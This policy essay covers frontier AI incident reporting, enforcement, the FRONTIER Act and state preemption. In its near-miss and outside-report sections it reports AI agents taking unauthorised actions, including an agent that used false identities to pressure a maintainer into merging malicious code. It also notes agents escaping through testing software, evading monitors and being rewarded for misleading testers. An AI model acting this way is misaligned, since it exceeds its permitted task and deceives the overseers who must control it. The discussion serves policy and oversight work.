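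A regulator also has to share what it learns from incidents with other developers. If one developer discovers that agents can escape through a common piece of testing software, the others need to know that week. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish a formal report to an authority from a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. SB 53 mainly provides for formal reports. It requires officials to review developers' reports and lets them forward reports to other government bodies, but it does not require them to check that the developer fixed the problem or to alert other developers.

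### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief argues that the existing rules in the US states and the EU do not reliably bring incidents to light or turn them into improvements. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
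4. Require more reliable attribution, so that investigators can trace an action to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect a company that reports from some legal consequences.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Attacks by AI agents need better attribution. In May, autonomous agents hijacked a German website, but the public learned of a link to OpenAI only in September, when Reuters reported it. If victims do not know whose agent attacked them, they do not know whom to ask for logs, and officials cannot tell whether several attacks came from the same faulty model.

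Including training and evaluation would also matter, because so many of the known incidents happened at those stages. California's form already has a question about internal use, so the act does not exclude it. These incidents usually fall outside the act because it requires injury or enormous damage. If legislators accepted GovAI's second recommendation but kept that requirement, most of these incidents could still go unreported.

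Data preservation should be the least contentious of the seven, since the federal guidance already recommends much of it. Independent investigations cost more and expose trade secrets. A legislature could reserve them for cases where an agent reached outside systems or evaded its monitors, and let investigators decide which period to examine.

### Near misses and overload

Near misses can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. For example, an agent might try to reach the internet and fail only because of a network rule that an engineer was about to delete. Nobody outside the company would hear of it unless the company reported it, and another developer might already have deleted the same rule.

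The boundary between a near miss and a control incident can be hard to draw. In July AISI gave advanced agents a hacking challenge with internet access and some safeguards off. Agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Under the federal definitions this looks like a full control incident, though many people would call it a near miss, because the agent had already crossed the limits of its task when it contacted the maintainer.

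Officials could easily receive more reports than they can read. Suppose ten developers each run two million agent tests a month, and one test in 10,000 produces a near miss. Together they would send 2,000 reports a month. At three hours each, reviewing them would take 6,000 hours, the work of about 40 people. If developers sent full reports only for the most serious 2% and monthly counts for the rest, officials would have 40 reports to read, which would take about 120 hours.

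A well-run reporting system can handle a large volume of reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million since 1976, and recently about 100,000 a year. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in accounts of mistakes and hazards. Expert analysts read them, issue alerts about urgent problems and add many of the reports, with names removed, to a public database.

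AI officials would lack the precise vocabulary that pilots and controllers share. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for AI incidents. Without common categories, one developer may report an agent's blocked connection as a near miss, while another may consider it routine.

Counts of reported near misses can also mislead. Suppose one developer has 100 near misses and detects 90, while another has 300 and detects 60. The second would look safer in a public table, despite having three times as many near misses and much worse monitoring. NASA's voluntary reports are limited in a similar way because nobody knows how many events went unreported. A regulator should use near-miss reports to find causes, not to rank companies by their totals.

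The overload objection is therefore a good reason to require short reports and clear categories for near misses, but a weak reason to exempt near misses from reporting. Without those reports, officials may learn about a weakness only after an agent has caused serious harm.

### Safe harbours and candour

A useful report can also incriminate the company that writes it, because it may show when engineers found a fault, what they knew and which safeguards failed. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors could want the same facts. Lawyers in the National Law Review advise companies to consider running incident investigations under a lawyer's direction, to keep the findings legally protected. That is reasonable advice for a company, but other developers may learn less from the incident as a result.

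Companies often fail to report incidents even when they are the victims. When the FBI gained access to the network of the ransomware gang Hive, it found that only about 20% of the gang's victims had reported to law enforcement. A developer whose own agent caused the damage has even more reason to keep quiet, particularly if it thinks nobody will trace the agent. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

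Aviation again offers a model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, generally waives the penalty for a pilot who broke a rule inadvertently and reported it to NASA within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, removes the names from the reports before sharing them.

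New York's office, by contrast, must consider forwarding incident reports to the state's attorney general, who can sue a developer for breaking the act. California's attorney general can also forward incident reports to other authorities. Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws, but this does not reassure a company worried about a lawsuit.

The aviation model does not fully suit AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who made a mistake. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most readers could guess which one had an agent filing visa forms. A company also has more to gain than a pilot from exploiting the rules. It might skip an expensive safeguard, wait until an incident occurs, and report it quickly to avoid the fine.

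A narrow safe harbour would avoid the worst of this. It could reduce or remove a fine when the developer reports promptly and fully, before anyone else exposes the incident. It would not protect a developer that had ignored a known danger, hidden evidence or failed to make promised repairs after an earlier report. Victims would keep their right to compensation. GovAI's idea of a pilot scheme is sensible because nobody yet knows whether this protection would persuade AI companies to report more. A two-year trial could compare the number and quality of reports before and after, although better monitoring during the trial would also increase the number.

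### The federal process since October

After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. On 3 November, Hoefer described that process as still being developed.

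The planned process covers more than the federal guidance. The task force wants reports of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, including those caused by outsiders, while the guidance concentrates on agents that cross a boundary by themselves. "Immediately" also needs a definition. It could mean within an hour of the first alarm, when a company may know almost nothing, or as soon as engineers have confirmed what happened. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would provide both early warning and a confirmed account, and EU rules already work this way.

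It is also unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the task force, since Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Under the guidance, which is voluntary too, companies should meet their existing legal duties, such as reporting cyberattacks to CISA, and are invited to share further details with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

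A developer could soon have to report one event to three states, the EU's AI Office and several federal agencies, each with its own definitions and form. During an attack, the few engineers trying to stop the agents may also have to answer all the questions. Governments could agree on a common form for the first report, even if they keep different rules on who must file it. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment measures and the effects, so that organisations in different countries can compare cases.

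### Reports from outside the laboratories

Developers can see what their agents attempted, but often not the effect on outside systems. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, according to a TechRadar article. The article's own count is above 80 incidents, about half of which reached an outside party. The writer's company sells security services, so he benefits if businesses worry about such attacks, and nobody has independently confirmed his total. But his central point about developers' limited view is sound. The logs of a bank or a hospital can show what an agent did on its systems, and the agent is less likely to have written them.

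California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but officials only have to review reports from frontier developers. This protects a small office from thousands of minor complaints about chatbots. It also means that a detailed warning from a hospital's security team could go unread, even if the developer doesn't know that its agent was in the hospital's systems.

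Open-weight models make outside reports more important, because their developers cannot monitor how people use them. For example, a delivery company's agent, running on a downloaded model, might break into a supplier's system to correct an address and corrupt 3,000 orders. The two companies would have evidence of the incident, but the model's developer would not. If the model is below the compute threshold, SB 53 only encourages a frontier developer to report such an incident. It neither requires nor encourages anyone else to report it, including the delivery company and the supplier.

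Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that deploy it. They write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and that half the downloads were for tools designed to work in unconstrained environments. They also argue that reinforcement learning can reward a model for misleading testers and investigators, which is another reason to collect evidence the model cannot influence.

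Legislators could limit the reporting duty to organisations whose agents enter somebody else's systems without permission, cause serious harm or evade attempts to stop them. A duty on every business that uses an agent would be excessive, because it would cover minor errors such as a bakery's agent ordering too much flour. Victims could report voluntarily to the same office, which would have to read any report that included logs or other technical evidence. Officials could then learn about a dangerous open-weight model that no developer is monitoring.

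## Who enforces the duties, and against whom

A hospital's warning about a rogue agent achieves little if the officials who read it cannot make the developer act. Enforcement needs a body with legal authority, enough information to spot a breach, staff who understand the technology, penalties large enough to change a company's decisions, and the practical ability to enforce them against the developer. Lacking one of these can make the others useless. For example, a regulator that can impose large fines won't collect anything from a company with no assets in its territory.

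Suppose a company skips a safety test it promised in its published risk plan, and earns an extra $10 million by releasing the model before a rival. If officials have a one in four chance of finding out and the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected fine is at most $250,000. That alone will not deter the company, though bad publicity and lawsuits may. The maximum would have to exceed $40 million for the expected fine to outweigh the gain.

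### Four regulators compared

| | Who enforces | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties on general-purpose models: August 2025. Commission's enforcement powers: August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
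| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general, with the state emergency agency | January 2027; risk plans and audits from January 2028 | Same as New York |

New York's fines were once much higher. Mondaq reports that the bill Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but that her press release already gave the lower figures because amendments were expected. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue under its act. Illinois's emergency agency can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model in the state without registering, according to the National Law Review.

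The Commission has the widest authority of the four. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The state laws rely mainly on fines. New York may have a staffing advantage, because its office belongs to a department that already enforces cybersecurity rules against financial companies and can charge developers for the cost of supervision. California sends reports to an emergency management office and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general, so both bodies need people who can judge technical claims.

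The enforcement record is short because New York and Illinois cannot fine anyone under their acts until 2027, and the Commission has had powers over these models only since August 2026. California's act has been in force longest, but in its best-known test, the Hugging Face breach, state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to file a report.

### How large the fines are

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. A fine of 3% of global turnover would be $15 million for the smaller developer and $600 million for the larger one. A fixed maximum fine is therefore a weaker penalty for larger companies, and the companies with the most capable models tend to be large.

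A state can seek a separate fine for each violation, such as failing to publish reports on five models. Even $5 million in fines would matter little to the larger company. Daily fines put more pressure on a developer that refuses to correct a breach. At $1 million a day, a month's delay would cost $30 million, or 6% of the smaller company's annual revenue.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would introduce daily fines and create a federal regulator. It began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered subjects such as research funding and worker training. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the sponsors split the draft because a single bill might have had to pass through up to eight House committees. They introduced the rules for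 frontier models as H.R. 9925 on 23 July.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the outside bodies that assess the largest developers. The federal attorney general could sue a developer that broke the transparency and reporting rules for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could also sue.

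If the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets the state resume if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. This spares a developer two simultaneous lawsuits, but a lenient federal attorney general could delay a state that wanted a tougher result.

The duties would start at different times. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the first rules. Developers already in the "large" tier would need a published risk plan and would have to hire their first yearly auditor by 1 March 2028. The very largest developers would also have to hire a verifier for continuous assessment, within a year of the Under Secretary licensing one able to take on a client. If that happened on 1 January 2028, a developer could wait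 until 1 January 2029.

A verifier would have to report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the response. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, many organisations might refuse work that could expose them to claims for billions of dollars. But the immunity would also cover ordinary carelessness, so the main incentive for verifiers to do the job well would be the threat of losing their licence.

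### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to the whole model or only to some users, purposes or means of access. For example, the Secretary could let a company keep selling its model but bar it from giving agents internet access until it installed better monitoring.

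A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

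These rules would address several complaints about the June 2026 directive that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5. The Secretary would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", along with the conditions for lifting the order and any repair that would remove the danger. Congress would receive a copy. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still use export controls on other grounds, so a similar dispute could still arise.

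The imminence standard also limits the power. Suppose testers find that a model can design a dangerous virus, but its developer has stored it securely and does not plan to release it for six months. The developer could argue that no catastrophe is impending. If the Secretary waits until the week of the release, there will be little time to examine the evidence.

### The November revision

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The next day Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

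The new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan might proceed without him. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

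Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need some Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require, and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. At a debate on 1 December, a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate all doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

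Other proposals are more restrictive. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency is in place. Two others, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's own CLAIM Act, would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Victims could then enforce the law themselves, regardless of an attorney general's priorities, but they would first have to discover whose agent did the damage.

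### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

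The accord took effect without a vote in Congress, which is its main advantage over the FRONTIER Act. But it is voluntary, so a signatory that dismisses its auditor faces no fine under the accord, and a company that never signed has made no commitments. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a company's false public claim to follow the accord as deception under existing consumer law. Otherwise the accord depends on publicity and on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

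The companies could use the accord to try out audits before a law requires them. Legislators would learn more from this if the auditors published their methods and any limits on their access.

### The dispute over preemption

Congress can preempt (displace) state law in two main ways. A federal ceiling bars states from adding stricter rules on the same subject, while a federal floor allows stricter state rules but requires companies in every state to meet a federal minimum. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a ceiling for transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November summary changes it to a floor.

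In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal state laws, so Trump used the order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The administration also lobbies states directly. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that a bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which had passed a state House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate.

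Supporters of a ceiling first cite the cost of complying with different rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warns that states may define AI products differently. He points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the information they need to do it. That conflict is real but does not come from the frontier laws. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, and a developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest. The cost is therefore modest today, though it could grow if twenty more states wrote their own versions.

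CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This is an industry estimate based on CCIA's own assumptions, and Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of it, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. In the same analysis, he counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what companies would save if Congress displaced the three frontier laws.

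A better argument for a ceiling is that a frontier model is usually the same product in every state. If California requires a slower release, people in Texas may wait too, although they cannot vote in California. A national legislature is a more natural place to decide such questions. The White House made a related argument in March 2026. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), its legislative framework urged Congress to stop states from governing areas better suited to the federal government or acting against the national strategy for AI dominance. The framework also opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, but without a capable federal regulator, a ceiling would leave nobody to enforce the duties.

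Defenders of state laws reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". Illinois has already gone further than California by requiring audits, and the federal bill now includes them. But the state laws are flawed as experiments because nobody can compare a state that requires audits with one that does not. The same few companies operate in every state and will often adopt one policy nationwide. States can still find out whether a rule is workable, and the Hugging Face breach has already exposed a gap in California's definition of an incident.

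Opponents of a ceiling also fear that it would freeze the rules. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state protections in court. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but the sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date. The Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for risk plans every year, but could update only what the statute allows, and states could not step in if the Under Secretary did nothing.

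Preemption split people who otherwise supported federal rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet, but thought its preemption would make it harmful overall. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Some critics softened their positions when the July bill appeared. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser praised its narrower preemption and its audits.

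A floor would protect states' freedom to experiment but give companies less uniformity. Courts would also face hard questions about which state laws are more protective. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours instead of the federal 72, but covered only half as many kinds of incident, a judge would have to decide whether to assess the law as a whole or clause by clause. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests writing the strongest state protections into federal law, then letting courts set aside a state rule only when it directly conflicts with a federal one. Companies would have less reason to fear a patchwork of state rules if the federal standard were already strict.

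A floor is the safer choice while the federal rules are untested, because it keeps the country's only mandatory audits in place if those rules prove weak. States will have less reason to add their own rules if the federal ones work well. Congress could require every state to accept the same reporting form, which would remove much of the paperwork without lowering standards.

### A foreign developer with no local office

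Suppose a company in Singapore publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The company earns $600 million a year and has no office, staff or bank account in the United States or Europe.

California's definition of a large developer doesn't depend on where a developer is based, so on a plain reading it covers this company. The attorney general would still need to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction, and then collect any fine abroad. Illinois requires registration only if the company develops, deploys or operates the model in the state, and the company might dispute that putting a file on the internet counts. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", which makes the authority over the company clearer but doesn't make a fine easier to collect.

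The EU's act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The act presumes such risk above a compute threshold, which this model exceeds. If the company ignored the rule, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

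Officials have more influence over local companies that offer the model to customers. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knew of the order and acted together with the developer. That might include an American cloud company that hosts the model under a contract with the developer, but probably not someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights and was running them alone.

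A foreign developer's need for customers may give regulators their best leverage over it. A developer that wants to sell to European banks has a reason to appoint a representative and answer the Commission's letters, while one that gives its model away and earns all its money at home has much less to lose by refusing.

### China and South Korea

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures have no tier based on training compute, and they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They would not cover a powerful model used only inside a laboratory, even though American or European regulators might worry most about such a model.

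The measures also let China's internet regulator have other agencies take technical action, such as blocking, against foreign services that break the rules. This allows China to act against a company with no local assets, but it restricts access to information more than most democracies would accept.

South Korea's approach is closer to the American one. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its compute threshold for safety duties is also 10^26 operations. Developers above it must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to manage safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a Korean representative. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is 0.004% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year. The government also promised a grace period of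 at least a year.

Weak enforcement is common elsewhere too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examines public information on 24 countries. Most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in testing models, checking compliance or holding companies accountable. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study measures preparations on paper, so it can't show how well a country would handle an actual breach.

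### A start-up just below the line

An American start-up that trained a frontier model, earned $490 million last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years would have only the lighter duties in California. If it failed to report an incident, it would face no fine under SB 53, because the act's penalties apply only to large developers. The National Law Review describes the Illinois penalties as having the same limit.

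The FRONTIER Act would also put this company in the lowest tier, because it has spent less than $1 billion. But the company could face fines of up to $1 million a day for the same silence. In Europe, the company's revenue would not reduce its duties if its model posed systemic risk.

If revenue rose 4% to $510 million, the company would enter the upper tier in the three states. Once the audit rules start in 2028, Illinois will give it 90 days to hire an auditor. A growing company is unlikely to turn away $20 million of business to avoid this, but it may need help preparing. Legislators could make growth easier by phasing in the heavier duties over a year. They could also apply fines for unreported incidents to every frontier developer from the start, since exempting smaller developers from those fines does little to spare them paperwork.

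### Compliance costs and competition

Most small businesses have no duties under the frontier laws. Schruers argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state, which may be true of AI laws in general. The direct costs of a high revenue threshold fall on incumbents. The June federal draft set its threshold at $500 million, which would have captured OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

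There is little direct evidence yet of what these duties cost, because California's act is less than a year old and no company has paid for an audit under the Illinois law. Many of the costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of revenue from smaller developers, even within the upper tier. If a risk plan, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of revenue from a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.025% from one with $20 billion. The smaller company would also have fewer lawyers to handle the work.

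Large companies may therefore accept rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from large AI developers and safety advocates, Saxena reports. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the June draft. This support does not prove that incumbents wrote the rules for their own benefit, since they may want protection from state laws or consider audits reasonable because they already do much of the work.

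Legislators can test for favouritism by looking at who pays and who can withhold approval. Fees proportional to revenue would help smaller developers, as would a public audit standard that any qualified firm could apply. A rule that let established companies choose the standard or control access to the few approved auditors would be much more suspect.

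## The argument for acting before risks become harder to manage

A legislature could avoid the costs of regulation for now by waiting until the dangers of AI are clearer. Supporters of early rules think this would be a mistake. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some models can help cause severe harm, or soon will be able to.
2. Nobody can undo certain steps, such as publishing a model's weights or losing them to a thief.
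3. Control gets harder as capabilities spread and as companies and their customers come to depend on existing arrangements.
4. Useful measures are already available.
5. Tiers keep the cost of those measures low, because few developers have the heaviest duties.

The argument's conclusion is that regulators should act now. But "act" may mean requiring a report, limiting who may use a model or stopping its release, and someone who accepts all five premises could still support only a reporting requirement.

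### How severe the harm could be

The evidence is strongest for hacking. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

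Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. It also finished a second simulation that no earlier model had finished. In February the institute had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would grow about 14-fold in the 18 months a bill might take to become law and come into force. The institute does not offer the trend as a forecast, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

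The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks. A small hospital with few security staff therefore has more reason to worry than a large bank.

The evidence on biology is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small (P = 0.759).

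Opponents of early rules can fairly cite this result. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so those filters do not explain the result. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle a flask better than text does. The AI Security Institute found earlier that models help novices write a feasible protocol. The two findings are compatible, since a person can have good instructions and still fail to carry them out in the lab.

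However, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people succeeded in either group. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis done after the trial pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them are improving. They also did not test trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes.

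The premise is therefore well supported for attacks on poorly defended networks but unproven for novices who want to make a pathogen. If a legislature treats both dangers as equally established, its rules will probably be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

### The value of keeping options open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a way to value the chance to change one's mind. For example, a government might want to build a dam worth 10 in a valley. The untouched valley has a 30% chance of being worth 30 and a 70% chance of being worth nothing, so its average value is 9. Based on average values alone, the government should build.

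Now add a survey that will reveal the valley's true value next year, and let a year's delay cost 1. If the government waits, it keeps the valley when it is worth 30 and builds the dam when it is not:

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 15

Waiting is now better than building, although the average value of the valley has not changed. Economists call this benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

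Publishing a model's weights resembles building the dam because it cannot be undone. A company that keeps a model on its own servers for three more months can still publish the weights afterwards. However, the comparison supports only rules about irreversible steps, and releasing a hosted model is much easier to correct, as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 showed.

The result also depends on Arrow and Fisher's assumption, noted by Hanemann (1985) in *Quasi-Option Value*, that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. But much of what people know about AI models comes from using them. If nobody outside the company tries a model, a year's delay may reveal little about how criminals would misuse it or how much it would help defenders. A developer can reduce this problem by first offering the model as a hosted service, which produces evidence from real use while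 the company can still withdraw the model.

### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a broader problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, a town can easily redraw the route of a planned road. Once shops and houses line the road, the town knows how bad the traffic is, but moving the road would mean compensating hundreds of owners. Collingridge advised choosing options that people can correct cheaply later.

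The *International AI Safety Report* calls the problem Ziosi described the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or risk waiting until people have been harmed. The dilemma can arise even before a technology is entrenched, because a new AI capability can appear within months.

Politicians have opposed early rules by citing the need for evidence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

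Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting the standard of proof too high can prevent the evidence from appearing. Developers have much of the relevant information and may prefer to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

A run of uneventful model releases can make the next one look safer than it is, especially if each model is more capable than the last. Similarly, the space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth in 1986. A shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine in a row 63% of the time (0.95^9).

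Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Companies in those industries used scientific uncertainty to protect their profits, but that doesn't mean everyone who asks for evidence about AI has the same motive, and many have nothing to gain from delay.

Whether control gets harder depends on what officials are trying to control. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The short lag between hosted models and comparable open-weight ones already shows this.

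But society can get better at limiting the damage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of early internet worms, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded with automated testing, rewards for reporting flaws, and better ways to distribute fixes. Governments did not have to restrict access to computers. The premise is therefore more convincing about who has a capability than about how much harm it will do.

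### Measures that are ready, and what they cost

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules about what a developer may do, such as a ban on selling a model, from process rules about how it must go about its work, such as a duty to register the model or document its risks. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing evidence.

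One paper lists 15 measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which AI risk is most serious. These include registration, risk assessments, records of how to shut a model down, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In the paper's February 2025 comparison of countries, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government institute for AI. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted several of the others.

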